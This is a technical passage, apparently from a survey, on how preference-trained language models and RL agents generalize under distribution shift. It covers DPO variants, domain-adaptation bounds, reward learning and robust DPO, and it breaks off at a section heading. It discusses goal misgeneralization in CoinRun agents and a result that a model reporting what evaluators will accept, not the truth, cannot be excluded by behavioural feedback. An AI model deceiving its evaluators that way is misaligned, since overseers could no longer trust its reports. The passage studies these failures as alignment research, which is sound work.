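SRPO has an advantage over IPO when β is small. At β = 0.1, y2 moves ahead of y0, by 54 percent to 45. As β goes to zero, each completion's Z* comes to depend only on its strongest rival. Every other completion loses to the Condorcet winner more than half the time, while no rival beats the winner that often, so SRPO gives the winner all the probability. In the same limit, IPO gives all the probability to whichever completion has the best average against μ. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that Nash learning without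 a penalty also respects versions of the first two requirements.

If preferences satisfy a stronger consistency condition, as Bradley–Terry preferences always do, IPO ranks completions correctly for every sampling distribution μ, and μ affects only their probabilities. For example, with three completions scored 2, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, IPO makes the best completion 7.7 times as likely as the second-best under uniform sampling, and 9.3 times as likely when 80 percent of samples are the best completion. IPO's solution therefore still depends on μ under Bradley–Terry preferences, unlike DPO's.

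### When the conditions fail

Full support is the easiest condition to break. If μ never produces y2, no term of SRPO's loss contains the generator's probability for y2, and the loss can reach its minimum with that probability anywhere from near zero to near one. The formula for π* still assigns y2 a definite value, but that value depends on how often judges would prefer y2 to the others, and they never made those comparisons. In theory, μ has full support because a language model gives every possible text some positive probability, but a dataset of 93,000 comparisons contains almost none of those texts.

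The next condition is a well-specified model, which SRPO has because its reviser adds flexibility. A flexible enough network could both generate and revise answers without either role affecting the other, but a real network has limited capacity, and changing how it does one also changes how it does the other.

An extreme case makes the danger plain. Suppose the network ignores the draft, so that π†(y'|y,x) = π(y'|x), and the same holds for the reference. Then R(y'|y) = G(y'), and both parts of the SRPO loss reduce to the squared error of

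p(y' ≻ y|x) = 1/2 + β [G(y') − G(y)].

This is the same regression as IPO's, so it has the same solution whatever the value of α, and that solution again depends on μ. SRPO models evidently do use the draft, because their revisions improve on it, so a real model lies somewhere between IPO and the theorem, though nobody seems to have measured where.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a similar repair for DPO, called AuxDPO. It adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fit can match the true scores when the policy class is too small. AuxDPO predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Another standard remedy for a misspecified model is to weight each training example by how much more common it is in the target distribution than in the training data. To do this, the developer must be able to describe the target distribution and have training data that cover it.

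With finite data, the results depend on μ even when all other conditions are met. In Choi and colleagues' simulation with 10,000 pairs, the comparison that matters is between y0 and y2. Uniform sampling gives about 2,200 such pairs and skewed sampling about 450, so the standard error of the estimated 70 percent preference for y2 rises from 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. If y0 and y2 each made up only 1 percent of the samples, the data would contain about two such pairs.

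*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) makes this precise for a large set of well-specified problems. With n training examples, the prediction loss on the target distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n.

Here I_S measures how much information a training example gives about each parameter, and I_T measures how much predictions on the target depend on that parameter. The error is large when the target depends heavily on parameters about which the training data give little information. Ordinary maximum likelihood achieves this rate, and no method using the same data can improve on it by more than a constant factor, so a better objective can't make up for comparisons missing from the data.

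### The joint loss alone leaves the generator undetermined

Choi and colleagues ran their three-completion simulation at α = 0, where the loss doesn't determine the generator even with full support, unlimited data and two separate policies.

Swapping y and y' in the joint loss's equation gives the same equation, and comparing a completion with itself gives no constraint. Three completions therefore give only three equations, too few to determine even the reviser's six free parameters.

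A solution exists for every generator, though counting alone doesn't prove it, since probabilities must be positive and sum to one. The equations fix only the ratio between the chance of changing y into y' and the chance of changing y' into y. They don't involve the chance that the reviser returns a draft unchanged. So the reviser can make all the changes rarely, in the right ratios, and leave the draft unchanged the rest of the time.

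Take a generator that writes y1, the worst completion, 98 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. With β = 1 and uniform references, the following reviser gives it a joint loss of zero, up to rounding:

| Draft | Revised to y0 | Revised to y1 | Revised to y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.699 | 0.0015 | 0.300 |
| y1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| y2 | 0.201 | 0.0025 | 0.796 |

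The correct generator also has a joint loss of zero. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the reviser's own loss gives six equations that determine its six parameters, and the joint loss then determines the generator.

The simulation probably came out well because of where training started. If both policies start out uniform and the loss is replaced by its linear approximation at that point, plain gradient descent ends near 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40 for any μ with full support. That result is close to the right answer and independent of μ, but it comes from the starting point and the optimizer. Choi and colleagues used Adam rather than plain gradient descent, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what happened.

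### When the model supplies its own training data

The theorems so far concern a single round of training. Developers often train for several rounds, using the latest model to generate completions for the next round and sometimes as the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this with two parameters, λ and s. A fraction λ of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight s, and a fixed reference.

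An example with two completions, A and B, shows one way this goes wrong. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer A to B, the original reference is uniform and β is 1. For any μ, one round of IPO multiplies the odds of A by e^0.1, or about 1.105, which raises A's probability to 52.5 percent. If each new policy becomes the next reference (s = 1), every round multiplies the odds by the same factor. After 50 rounds A's probability is more than 99 percent, even though 40 percent of judges still prefer B. With s = 0.9, A's probability settles at 73 percent.

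Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preferences with a strongly consistent order. At s = 1 the policy collapses onto the top completion, and at s < 1 it can still come arbitrarily close to collapse when β is small. Independence from μ does not prevent this. SRPO divides the reference probability by Z*, and if the reviser's reference stays uniform, this multiplies the odds of A by the same 1.105 each round.

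If preferences run in a circle, the policy may never settle. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability 1/2 + m. With uniform fixed sources, IPO oscillates when

s² + m²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

For m = 0.4, a fixed reference and samples only from the current policy, any β below 0.23 is unstable. With s = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.53, and with s = 1 every β is unstable as long as λ is above zero. DPO has a similar condition with 16 times the second term, so it can oscillate at penalties up to four times as strong. Both methods are guaranteed to converge if the dependence on the current policy is weak enough and β is large enough. SRPO's independence from the sampling distribution would help here, because it cuts the feedback that runs through the samples.

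To test this on realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues built tables for sets of four completions from HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses that people scored on several qualities. They obtained 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. Raising s or λ/β produced stronger oscillations in the first group and near-total collapse in the second. The cycles are partly an artifact, because the researchers picked one quality at random to decide the preference for each pair. They also iterated the formulas directly instead of training a language model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

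### New judges

SRPO's solution contains p(y' ≻ y|x), so it changes when the judges' preferences change. If a new panel prefers the polite email to the professor only 30 percent of the time instead of 88, SRPO should multiply that email's odds by 0.82 instead of 1.46. A model trained on the old panel's judgments still multiplies them by 1.46. No choice of μ would have helped, because the old judges would have had the same preferences whichever completions were sampled.

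Some solutions change less than others when the panel of judges changes slightly. Munos and colleagues describe three types of judge whose pooled preferences form a cycle among three completions. If the types are equally common, the Nash equilibrium without a penalty gives each completion a probability of one third, and these probabilities shift only slightly when one type becomes slightly rarer. A policy that maximizes a fitted reward instead puts all its probability on one completion, and switches to another when a different type of judge becomes slightly more common than the rest. The equilibrium's robustness is limited to small changes. If only one type of judge remains, one completion always loses to another, and the equilibrium gives it zero probability.

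### A prompt that never occurs in training

Let x1 be the student's question about the late assignment, and let x2 be a request to write a fake bank notice that tricks people into giving up their passwords. For x2 the model can refuse or comply. DPO, IPO and SRPO all have a loss of the form

L(π) = ρ(x1) · L₁(π(·|x1)) + ρ(x2) · L₂(π(·|x2)),

where ρ is the distribution of prompts. (For SRPO, π here stands for both policies.) If x2 never occurs in training, ρ(x2) = 0 and the second term vanishes. A policy that always refuses x2 attains the minimum, and so does one that always complies. The KL penalty doesn't help, since it is also an average over training prompts and says nothing about how far the policy may move on x2.

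The SRPO theorem has the same limitation. Its formula gives a separate solution for each prompt, and the solution for x2 depends on preferences that the data do not contain. Munos and colleagues assume that every prompt has positive probability. This assumption is harmless for a theorem about the equilibrium, but it excludes the prompts that matter for transfer.

If x2 makes up one prompt in a thousand, unlimited data determine the policy on x2 as firmly as on x1, and raising its share to one in ten makes no difference. Even a finite dataset of 93,000 comparisons would include about 93 for x2 to learn from. But if x2 never appears, the loss contains no information about it.

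The trained model will still do something when it receives x2, and a toy model with one adjustable number w shows what decides it. Training on x1 adds w to the log odds of the polite email. Because the two prompts share parameters, it also adds k·w to the log odds of refusing x2, where k depends on how the network represents the two prompts. Suppose the model starts out refusing x2 half the time. DPO with β = 1 fits the 88 percent preference on x1 by setting w = 2. The result on x2 is then:

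| k | Chance of refusing x2 after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 12% |

A negative k is plausible, since a network might connect writing a polite email with doing what the user asks. All three models have identical training loss but differ in k, which comes from the architecture and from what the model learned before. The 50 percent in the middle row is the starting point. Other training data, such as a few refusals of similar requests, could also change the outcome. A guarantee that rules out the bottom row in advance would need an assumption that connects x2 to the prompts in the data.

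## What a guarantee for unseen prompts has to assume

When a model moves to a new task, its developer often has a record of what users ask but no labels showing how the model should answer. Domain adaptation theory addresses this situation by studying when a predictor trained on labeled examples from one distribution will work on another for which only unlabeled inputs are available. Its main results distinguish what the developer can measure from what the developer must assume.

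### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the best-known result, for predictors that make a yes-or-no decision. Preference data fit this form, with the judges' choice between two completions as the decision. Let h be a predictor from a class H, with error rate ε_S(h) on the old distribution and ε_T(h) on the new one. Apart from a correction for finite samples,

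ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ.

The first term is the error on the old task, which the developer can measure on held-out data.

The second term, ½ d, is a distance between the two distributions of inputs. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. If the pair with the largest difference agrees on almost every old input but disagrees on 30 percent of new ones, ½ d is about 0.3, and the old data provide little evidence about which predictor is right. Computing this distance requires no labels, because it depends only on the predictors' disagreements. In practice, one can estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance.

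The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single predictor in H achieves. Call that predictor h*.

The proof takes three steps. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most ½ d. On an old input, they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½ d gives the bound. If h has an error rate of 3 percent on old inputs, ½ d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, then its error rate on new inputs is at most 17 percent.

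For a large neural network, the bound rarely gives a useful number. The class is so flexible that two networks can give the same answers to every engineering question but different answers to every cooking question. This puts ½ d near 1, so the bound allows an error of 100 percent. The correction for finite samples is also large. With a million unlabeled inputs from each distribution, it is still about 0.68 for a class with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000, which is tiny by current standards.

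### Why the last term needs new labels

The distance and the old error can both be at or near zero while λ is close to 1, as in an example adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). A filter gives each prompt a risk score from 1 to 200, answers prompts that score below a cutoff and refuses the rest. Training prompts have even scores and new prompts have odd scores, with each score equally common. The filter should refuse every training prompt.

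Two filters with different cutoffs disagree on the prompts between those cutoffs. Any such range holds nearly equal shares of the odd and even scores, so ½ d is 0.01. If the model should also refuse every new prompt, λ is zero and a filter that refuses everything makes no errors. If the model should instead answer every new prompt, λ is 0.99, and any filter without training errors is wrong on at least 99 percent of new prompts.

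The developer has the same data in both cases. Whatever an algorithm decides for the new prompts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. This holds for every algorithm and any amount of training data. It also holds under covariate shift, where the correct decision for each prompt stays the same, because no prompt occurs in both distributions.

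A small λ isn't enough by itself either. Suppose the training prompts are spread evenly over the risk scale, and the model should answer the lowest 97 percent, refuse the next 2 percent and answer the top 1 percent. The new prompts all fall in the top 1 percent, but none is identical to a training prompt. If the model should answer them, a filter that answers everything is right on all of them and wrong on 2 percent of training prompts. If it should refuse them, a filter that refuses everything above the 97th percentile is right on all of them and wrong on 1 percent of training prompts. So λ is small in both cases, but we can't tell from the data which one holds.

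A small distance and a small λ are together sufficient for a guarantee. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that both are also necessary, and that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either one.

The second example also shows a danger in reweighting the training examples to match the target. Putting more weight on the top 1 percent produces a filter that answers everything, which is either always right or always wrong on the new prompts. Ordinary training picks the cutoff at 97 percent, which gives the opposite result in each case.

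With full support, unlimited data would be enough for a guarantee, but a finite amount may not be. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of samples an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the training task and the new task are related. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabeled inputs from the new task, which are easier to collect than labeled ones.

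### Two goals that fit the same training

For an agent that acts over many steps, the training data may not determine which goal it learns. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

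"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" all earn the same reward on every training level, so no number of additional levels like these would have separated them. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions. It gave its highest values to positions at the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

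Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agents go for it much more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Those training levels ruled out "go to the end", but they never had a coin on the left, so the data still didn't determine what to do about one. What the network learned happened to carry over to coins on the left.

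We can infer little about an agent's goal from how often it gets the coin unless we have a baseline. In a later *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, while a simple program that always moves right got it in 55.5 percent. They then tried ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, which used 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals, roughly "coin" and "right-hand end". An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin 65 percent of the time. When a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct goal, the figure rose to 72 percent. The paper describes this as using no new reward information, but the person's choice is a label from the new task, which is exactly the information missing in the impossibility results.

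*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests whether the outcome is at least predictable. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Although training had not constrained these choices, one score per object, used as in the Bradley–Terry model, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

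Shape usually mattered more than color in these agents. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 percent of the time. The two experiments used different objects and training setups, so the results don't contradict each other, but it is evidently unsafe to assume that networks generally favor shape. Brown and Young also found that a preference from the first training stage can persist through a second stage with a different goal, and that reversing the order of the stages can change the final preferences. An agent's behavior in a new situation therefore depends on its whole training history, not just the last objective.

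For language models, a similar ambiguity arises between telling the truth and telling evaluators what they will accept. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that answers questions about the weather, which evaluators check against instruments that work perfectly throughout training. A model that reports its own best estimate gets the same feedback as one that predicts the evaluators' verdict. If the wind gauge later jams at zero, the first model may still report wind while the second reports calm. The paper proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee the honest model, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest model is, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee from methods that examine the model's internals.

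### Carrying over a reward instead of a policy

A developer could also reuse a learned reward to train a new policy on the new task. If the reward captures what the demonstrator or judge wanted, it should still apply after changes that make the old behavior useless. But many rewards may also fit the training data.

A robot has two positions, Home and Goal, and two buttons. In training, button A takes it to Goal from either position, and button B takes it to Home. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts in Goal and 0 otherwise, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An expert always presses A. Then someone rewires the buttons to swap their effects. The table gives three rewards that all fit the expert's behavior.

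| Learned reward | Best button before the swap | Best button after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in Goal | A | B |
| 0.9 for arriving in Goal | A | B |
| 0.9 for pressing A | A | A |

With the last reward, the robot stays at Home forever after the swap and gets a true total of 0. With either of the other rewards, it presses B and gets a true total of 9.

These rewards are related by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s'. Here Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. Over a long run the additions cancel except for the value at the start, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. With Φ equal to 1 in Goal and 0 at Home, the true reward becomes 0.9 for arriving in Goal. As long as A always leads to Goal, that is the same as 0.9 for pressing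 A. The problem arises because a reward for pressing A builds in the button's old effect.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by letting the learned reward depend only on the current state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the learned reward explains the expert's behavior, the two differ by at most a constant. The learned reward then works no matter how the effects of actions change. The theorem also requires that chains of links connect all states in the training environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The robot's environment meets this condition because both positions are one step from Home.

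They also state a converse, that only a reward on the current state can still give the right policy after every change in the effects of actions. This is too strong. In the second row of the table, the reward for arriving in Goal depends on the next state, yet it gives the right policy whichever button leads there.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the current policy's, and trains the policy to make its steps harder for the classifier to distinguish from the expert's. The classifier contains a reward term g(s), which is the only part used in the new task, and a separate shaping term γh(s') − h(s), which absorbs the part of the learned reward that depends on the training environment.

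In one test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forward. Researchers then shrank and disabled two of the robot's legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With a state-only reward, the new policy averaged 130, compared with 315 for training on the true reward. Copying the old policy scored −59, and the robot failed to move forward. On a standard running task without any transfer, however, AIRL scored only 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,840 with an unrestricted one.

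The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model that writes one token at a time. Its state is the text so far, and each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Links therefore connect only texts that differ in their last token, so the condition fails. But the button problem could easily arise when a model uses tools. A reward model that has learned to reward the wording of a command will still reward it on a system where the command does something else.

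*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the ambiguity in general by grouping together all rewards that would produce the same data, even with an infinite amount of it. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

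Other ambiguities in the reward matter only after the environment changes. An expert's behavior doesn't constrain the reward for a step that cannot occur in the training environment. Before the swap, pressing A at Home never kept the robot there. A learned reward could assign 100 to that step and still fit the demonstrations, and after the swap the robot would stay at Home to collect it. A state-only reward rules this out because both environments have the same states, but the reward for a state that didn't exist in training would still be unconstrained.

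### Assumptions that could connect the tasks

One possible assumption is that the new task is close to the old one. In the Ben-David bound, this means a small distance and a small λ. In distributionally robust optimization, it means that the new task's distribution is in the set the method allows for. The assumption is plausible for next month's users of the same product, but much less so for a chat model that starts running commands, because its new inputs are easy to tell apart from the old ones.

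Another assumption is that the tasks share a stable mechanism, even if their inputs look different. Whether a model should refuse a request might depend on whether the answer would help someone do harm, rather than on the topic. If the model learned that rule, it could apply it to a topic it had never encountered. The state-only reward theorem and invariant risk minimization both rely on an assumption of this kind. In the theorem, the true reward stays fixed while the effects of actions change.

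Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, set out what such a guarantee requires for classification. In their model, each input reflects a causal factor and an environmental factor. The causal factor determines the label in the same way in every environment, while the environmental factor only correlates with the label. For refusals, the causal factor could be harmfulness and the environmental factor could be topic. They assume that there is unlimited data from each training environment, that inputs carry enough information about the causal factor to determine the label, and that the training environments together include every value of that factor.

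To be optimal in every environment, a predictor must then be optimal in each training environment, and its internal representation must keep all the information about the causal factor. The developer can test the first condition on held-out data, but can't test the second without knowing the causal factor.

Being optimal in the training environments becomes sufficient if any one of three further conditions holds:

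- The representation responds only to the causal factor.
- The training environments cover every combination of causal and environmental factors.
- The predictor remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves the causal factor alone.

To cover every combination, the training data would need both harmful and harmless requests on every topic. Any new environment would then only mix familiar combinations in new proportions, which isn't what most people hope for from generalization. The other two conditions require the developer to know which features are causal. Vuong and colleagues say that none of the three conditions can be verified with a limited number of training environments.

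They also offer an explanation for why methods built on these ideas often fail to beat ordinary training. A method that pushes toward a sufficient condition can violate a necessary one. Suppose 10 percent of requests are harmful in one environment and 60 percent in another. A method that forces the model's representations to have the same distribution in both environments also forces the model to refuse the same share of requests in both. Its error rates in the two environments must then add up to at least 50 percent, although a predictor without this constraint might make no errors.

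Removing information can do similar damage. In one of their experiments, a method trained on photos, paintings and cartoons used a penalty on keeping information about the input. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 cut accuracy on sketches from 83 to 44 percent. The penalty presumably removed features that mattered little for photos but are all that a sketch has.

To test the explanation, Vuong and colleagues built a method that aligns representations only among inputs with similar predicted labels. Averaged over five image datasets, it reached 64.6 percent accuracy, compared with 63.3 for ordinary training and 61.6 to 62.6 for five earlier invariance methods. They say that it beat all the alternatives on every dataset, but in their own table it trails several of them on two of the five. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training, produced a larger gain,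 reaching 66.9 percent without any invariance penalty. They suggest that averaging preserves more of the causal information, which fits their theory, but they argue for this only informally.

The third option is to assume that the old and new tasks come from the same population of tasks. Testing can then support a guarantee, but only about average behavior across that population, not about any particular task. If a model behaves well on 60 tasks drawn at random from the population, none of them used in training, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 5 percent of the population's tasks. With 300 tasks, the limit falls to 1 percent. These limits depend on the number of tasks tested, not on how many prompts each contains.

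The hardest assumption to meet is that new prompts are drawn at random from the same population as the training prompts. Attackers choose requests because the model handles them badly, and a new product may bring in tasks that the old population didn't contain. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 randomly drawn levels, which was enough for new levels of the same kind, but every level in that population had its coin at the right-hand end, so a guarantee based on that sample wouldn't cover levels with the coin elsewhere.

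## Training for the worst case in a chosen set of distributions

If a developer is willing to assume that the new task is close to the old one, training can use that assumption directly. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) treats training as a game. The learner picks a policy, an adversary picks a distribution from a set around the training data, and the learner tries to keep the loss low under the adversary's choice:

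min over θ, max over P in the set, of E_P[ loss(z; θ) ].

θ is the policy's parameters, and z is one record of preference data, made up of a prompt, two completions and a label for the preferred one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this worst-case objective to the DPO loss. Its set of distributions is a ball, meaning all distributions within a certain distance (the radius) of the training distribution. KLDPO measures that distance by KL divergence, and WDPO by Wasserstein distance.

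### What a KL ball contains

Suppose 1 percent of the training comparisons are about legal questions. If the adversary raises their share to q and keeps everything else in proportion, the KL divergence from the training distribution is

q log(q/0.01) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.99).

At q = 0.08 this is 0.099, so a radius of 0.1 lets the legal questions grow to about 8 percent of the data. They can grow to half of the data only if the radius is at least 1.6. But that radius also lets the adversary discard almost any four fifths of the data, because keeping only a fraction f requires a radius of log(1/f).

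If a prompt has zero probability in training, any distribution that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence from the training distribution, because the formula would divide by zero. The ball therefore excludes every distribution that could produce the request for a fake bank notice from the earlier example, however large the radius. With a finite dataset, the adversary can only reweight the records already in it.

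Robust training may add nothing for prompts that occur in training, because the ordinary DPO solution of a well-specified model is already optimal for every reweighting of those prompts, as with covariate shift in general. With unlimited data, robust training changes the solution only if the model can't fit every prompt or if the set of distributions also lets the preference verdicts change.

### The price of caution

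Within a KL ball, the verdicts can change. Suppose the data consist entirely of verdicts on the two emails to the professor, 88 percent of them favor the polite one, and β is 1. In the worst case, the judges are as evenly split as the ball allows, and the robust solution is the one DPO would find for that split.

| Radius | Lowest preference for the polite email in the ball | Factor by which training multiplies its odds |
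|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 2.5 |
| 0.43 or more | 50% or less | 1 |

If the new panel of judges prefers the polite email 71 percent of the time, the policy trained with a radius of 0.1 has a loss of 0.60, compared with 0.70 for DPO. If the preferences don't change, it has a loss of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for DPO. If the new panel prefers the blunt email, no radius produces a policy that agrees with it, because increasing the radius can at most leave the reference policy unchanged.

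This makes it hard to choose a single radius. Raising a 1 percent group to half of the data requires a radius of 1.6, but if judges agree 88 percent of the time throughout the dataset, a radius of 0.43 is already enough to stop training from changing anything. Jian and Yang's method avoids this conflict by limiting changes in prompts and verdicts separately, though the developer then has to choose several limits.

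Data from the old task can't determine the right radius either, because they don't measure how far the next task will be from the old one. With plenty of data, ordinary training does best on the old task by definition, so validation would pick a radius of zero. With less data, a small positive radius may help, but only because it reduces overfitting.

### How KLDPO finds the worst case

The worst distribution in a KL ball gives each record a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor high losses. KLDPO computes these weights from the current losses, takes a training step on the weighted loss, and repeats.

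The right τ for a given radius depends on the losses, which change as the model learns. KLDPO keeps τ fixed, so the effective radius changes during training. If all losses are equal, the weights are equal too, and the effective radius is zero.

The emails show what a fixed τ does. Let s be the log odds that the policy currently predicts for the polite email. A verdict for the blunt email then has a loss exactly s higher than a verdict for the polite one, so the weights lower the apparent log odds in the data from 2 to 2 − s/τ. Training stops when prediction and weighted data agree, at

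s = 2τ/(1 + τ).

DPO would reach the same policy with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ. Xu and colleagues used values of τ as low as 0.005, which makes this factor 201. Real datasets rarely contain many verdicts on the same pair, so the equivalence won't be exact for them, but it suggests that KLDPO works partly by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

The weights also don't distinguish legitimate minority opinions from labeling mistakes, since both have a high loss. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, warn that a few mislabeled records can therefore dominate training, and that DRO often produces overly conservative models. Their remedy, DoRA, multiplies each record's loss by an estimate of how much the record resembles the target distribution. The estimate comes from classifiers trained on examples from the target,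 and a developer facing an unknown task doesn't have such examples. In their experiments, they used the human-preferred answers in the existing dataset as the target examples.

### Moving records instead of reweighting them

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest version, a ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 10 percent of the records by a distance of 1, or 1 percent of them by a distance of 10. WDPO averages squared distances, so long moves count for more. The adversary can move records to prompts that never occurred in training, so it can now include the fake bank notice.

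Whether the chosen set covers a new task, and with which verdicts, depends on how the distance between texts is measured. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ in one word, so a distance that counts changed words puts them close together and puts a French translation of the first question far away. Suppose judges preferred clear instructions to a refusal for the first question. The adversary, which picks the worst distribution in the set, can change "process" to "person" and keep that verdict. A model that refuses the altered request then has a high loss on that record, so training for the worst case pushes it to comply. To keep the two questions apart, the distance would have to reflect what makes a request harmful, and specifying that would require solving much of the original problem.

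WDPO never searches for altered texts. It relies on an approximation, by which the worst-case loss is roughly

average loss + ρ · √(average squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the record).

The gradient measures how quickly the loss rises as a record starts to move, so the extra term favors policies whose loss is insensitive to small changes. Since words are discrete, Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. The distance between texts therefore depends on the embeddings. They also drop the square root to make training more stable.

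The approximation holds for a radius ρ that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows. This suits sampling error, which shrinks at the same rate, but the difference between two tasks does not shrink as the developer collects more data from the first.

### What the theorems bound

Xu and colleagues bound how accurately n records determine the robust population optimum. For both robust methods, the distance between the learned and optimal parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. The theorems do not show that the new task's distribution is in the ball.

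The constants are also large. With ten features, β = 0.1 and parameter vectors of length at most 1, the 95 percent bound on WDPO's error stays above the largest possible error until there are about 1.7 million comparisons, even with the best possible coverage of the features.

The proofs assume log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each completion's probability. They also assume that under every distribution in the ball, the compared completions differ in every feature direction. This second assumption conflicts with the method's purpose because it can fail when a feature distinguishes the completions only in rare cases, which robust training should protect. If a feature distinguishes them in only 5 percent of comparisons, a distribution that omits those comparisons has a KL divergence of log(1/0.95), or about 0.05, from the original. A KL ball of radius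 0.1 includes that distribution and so violates the assumption.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also point out a gap in the proofs. The supporting lemmas hold for parameters fixed in advance, but the proofs apply them to parameters learned from the same data. They close this gap for their own method, DRO-REBEL, and prove, under further conditions, that its error for KL and Wasserstein balls shrinks at the ordinary n^(−1/2) rate. They list the same rate for WDPO and KLDPO among their contributions but call it a conjecture in their conclusion.

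### Experiments with shifted preferences

In the most controlled experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences weighted 90 percent toward fear and 10 percent toward anger in the text, then tested it with increasing weight on anger. DPO's score fell steadily, while the scores of the two robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, stayed roughly level. A second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 qualities. After training on an equal mix of two qualities, both robust methods beat DPO on all five test measures, three of which were not used in training. Both experiments changed how responses were judged but kept the same kind of prompt. In each, one reward model supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the change was milder than switching to a new group of human judges might be.

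The third experiment trained three Llama models on overall ArmoRM scores and tested them on public benchmarks. The table shows three of the six benchmarks, with scores in percent.

| Model | Method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard math (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
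| | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 22 | 36 |

Some of these gains are large, but they may not come from robustness to a shift. After DPO, the 8B model did worse at math than the 1B model, so DPO probably damaged it, and KLDPO may simply have done less damage. Scores for the models before training would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them. All the Llama runs used β = 0.01, a very weak penalty. Given how KLDPO behaves on the emails, DPO with a larger β would have been an important comparison.

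### Sampling new answers in every round

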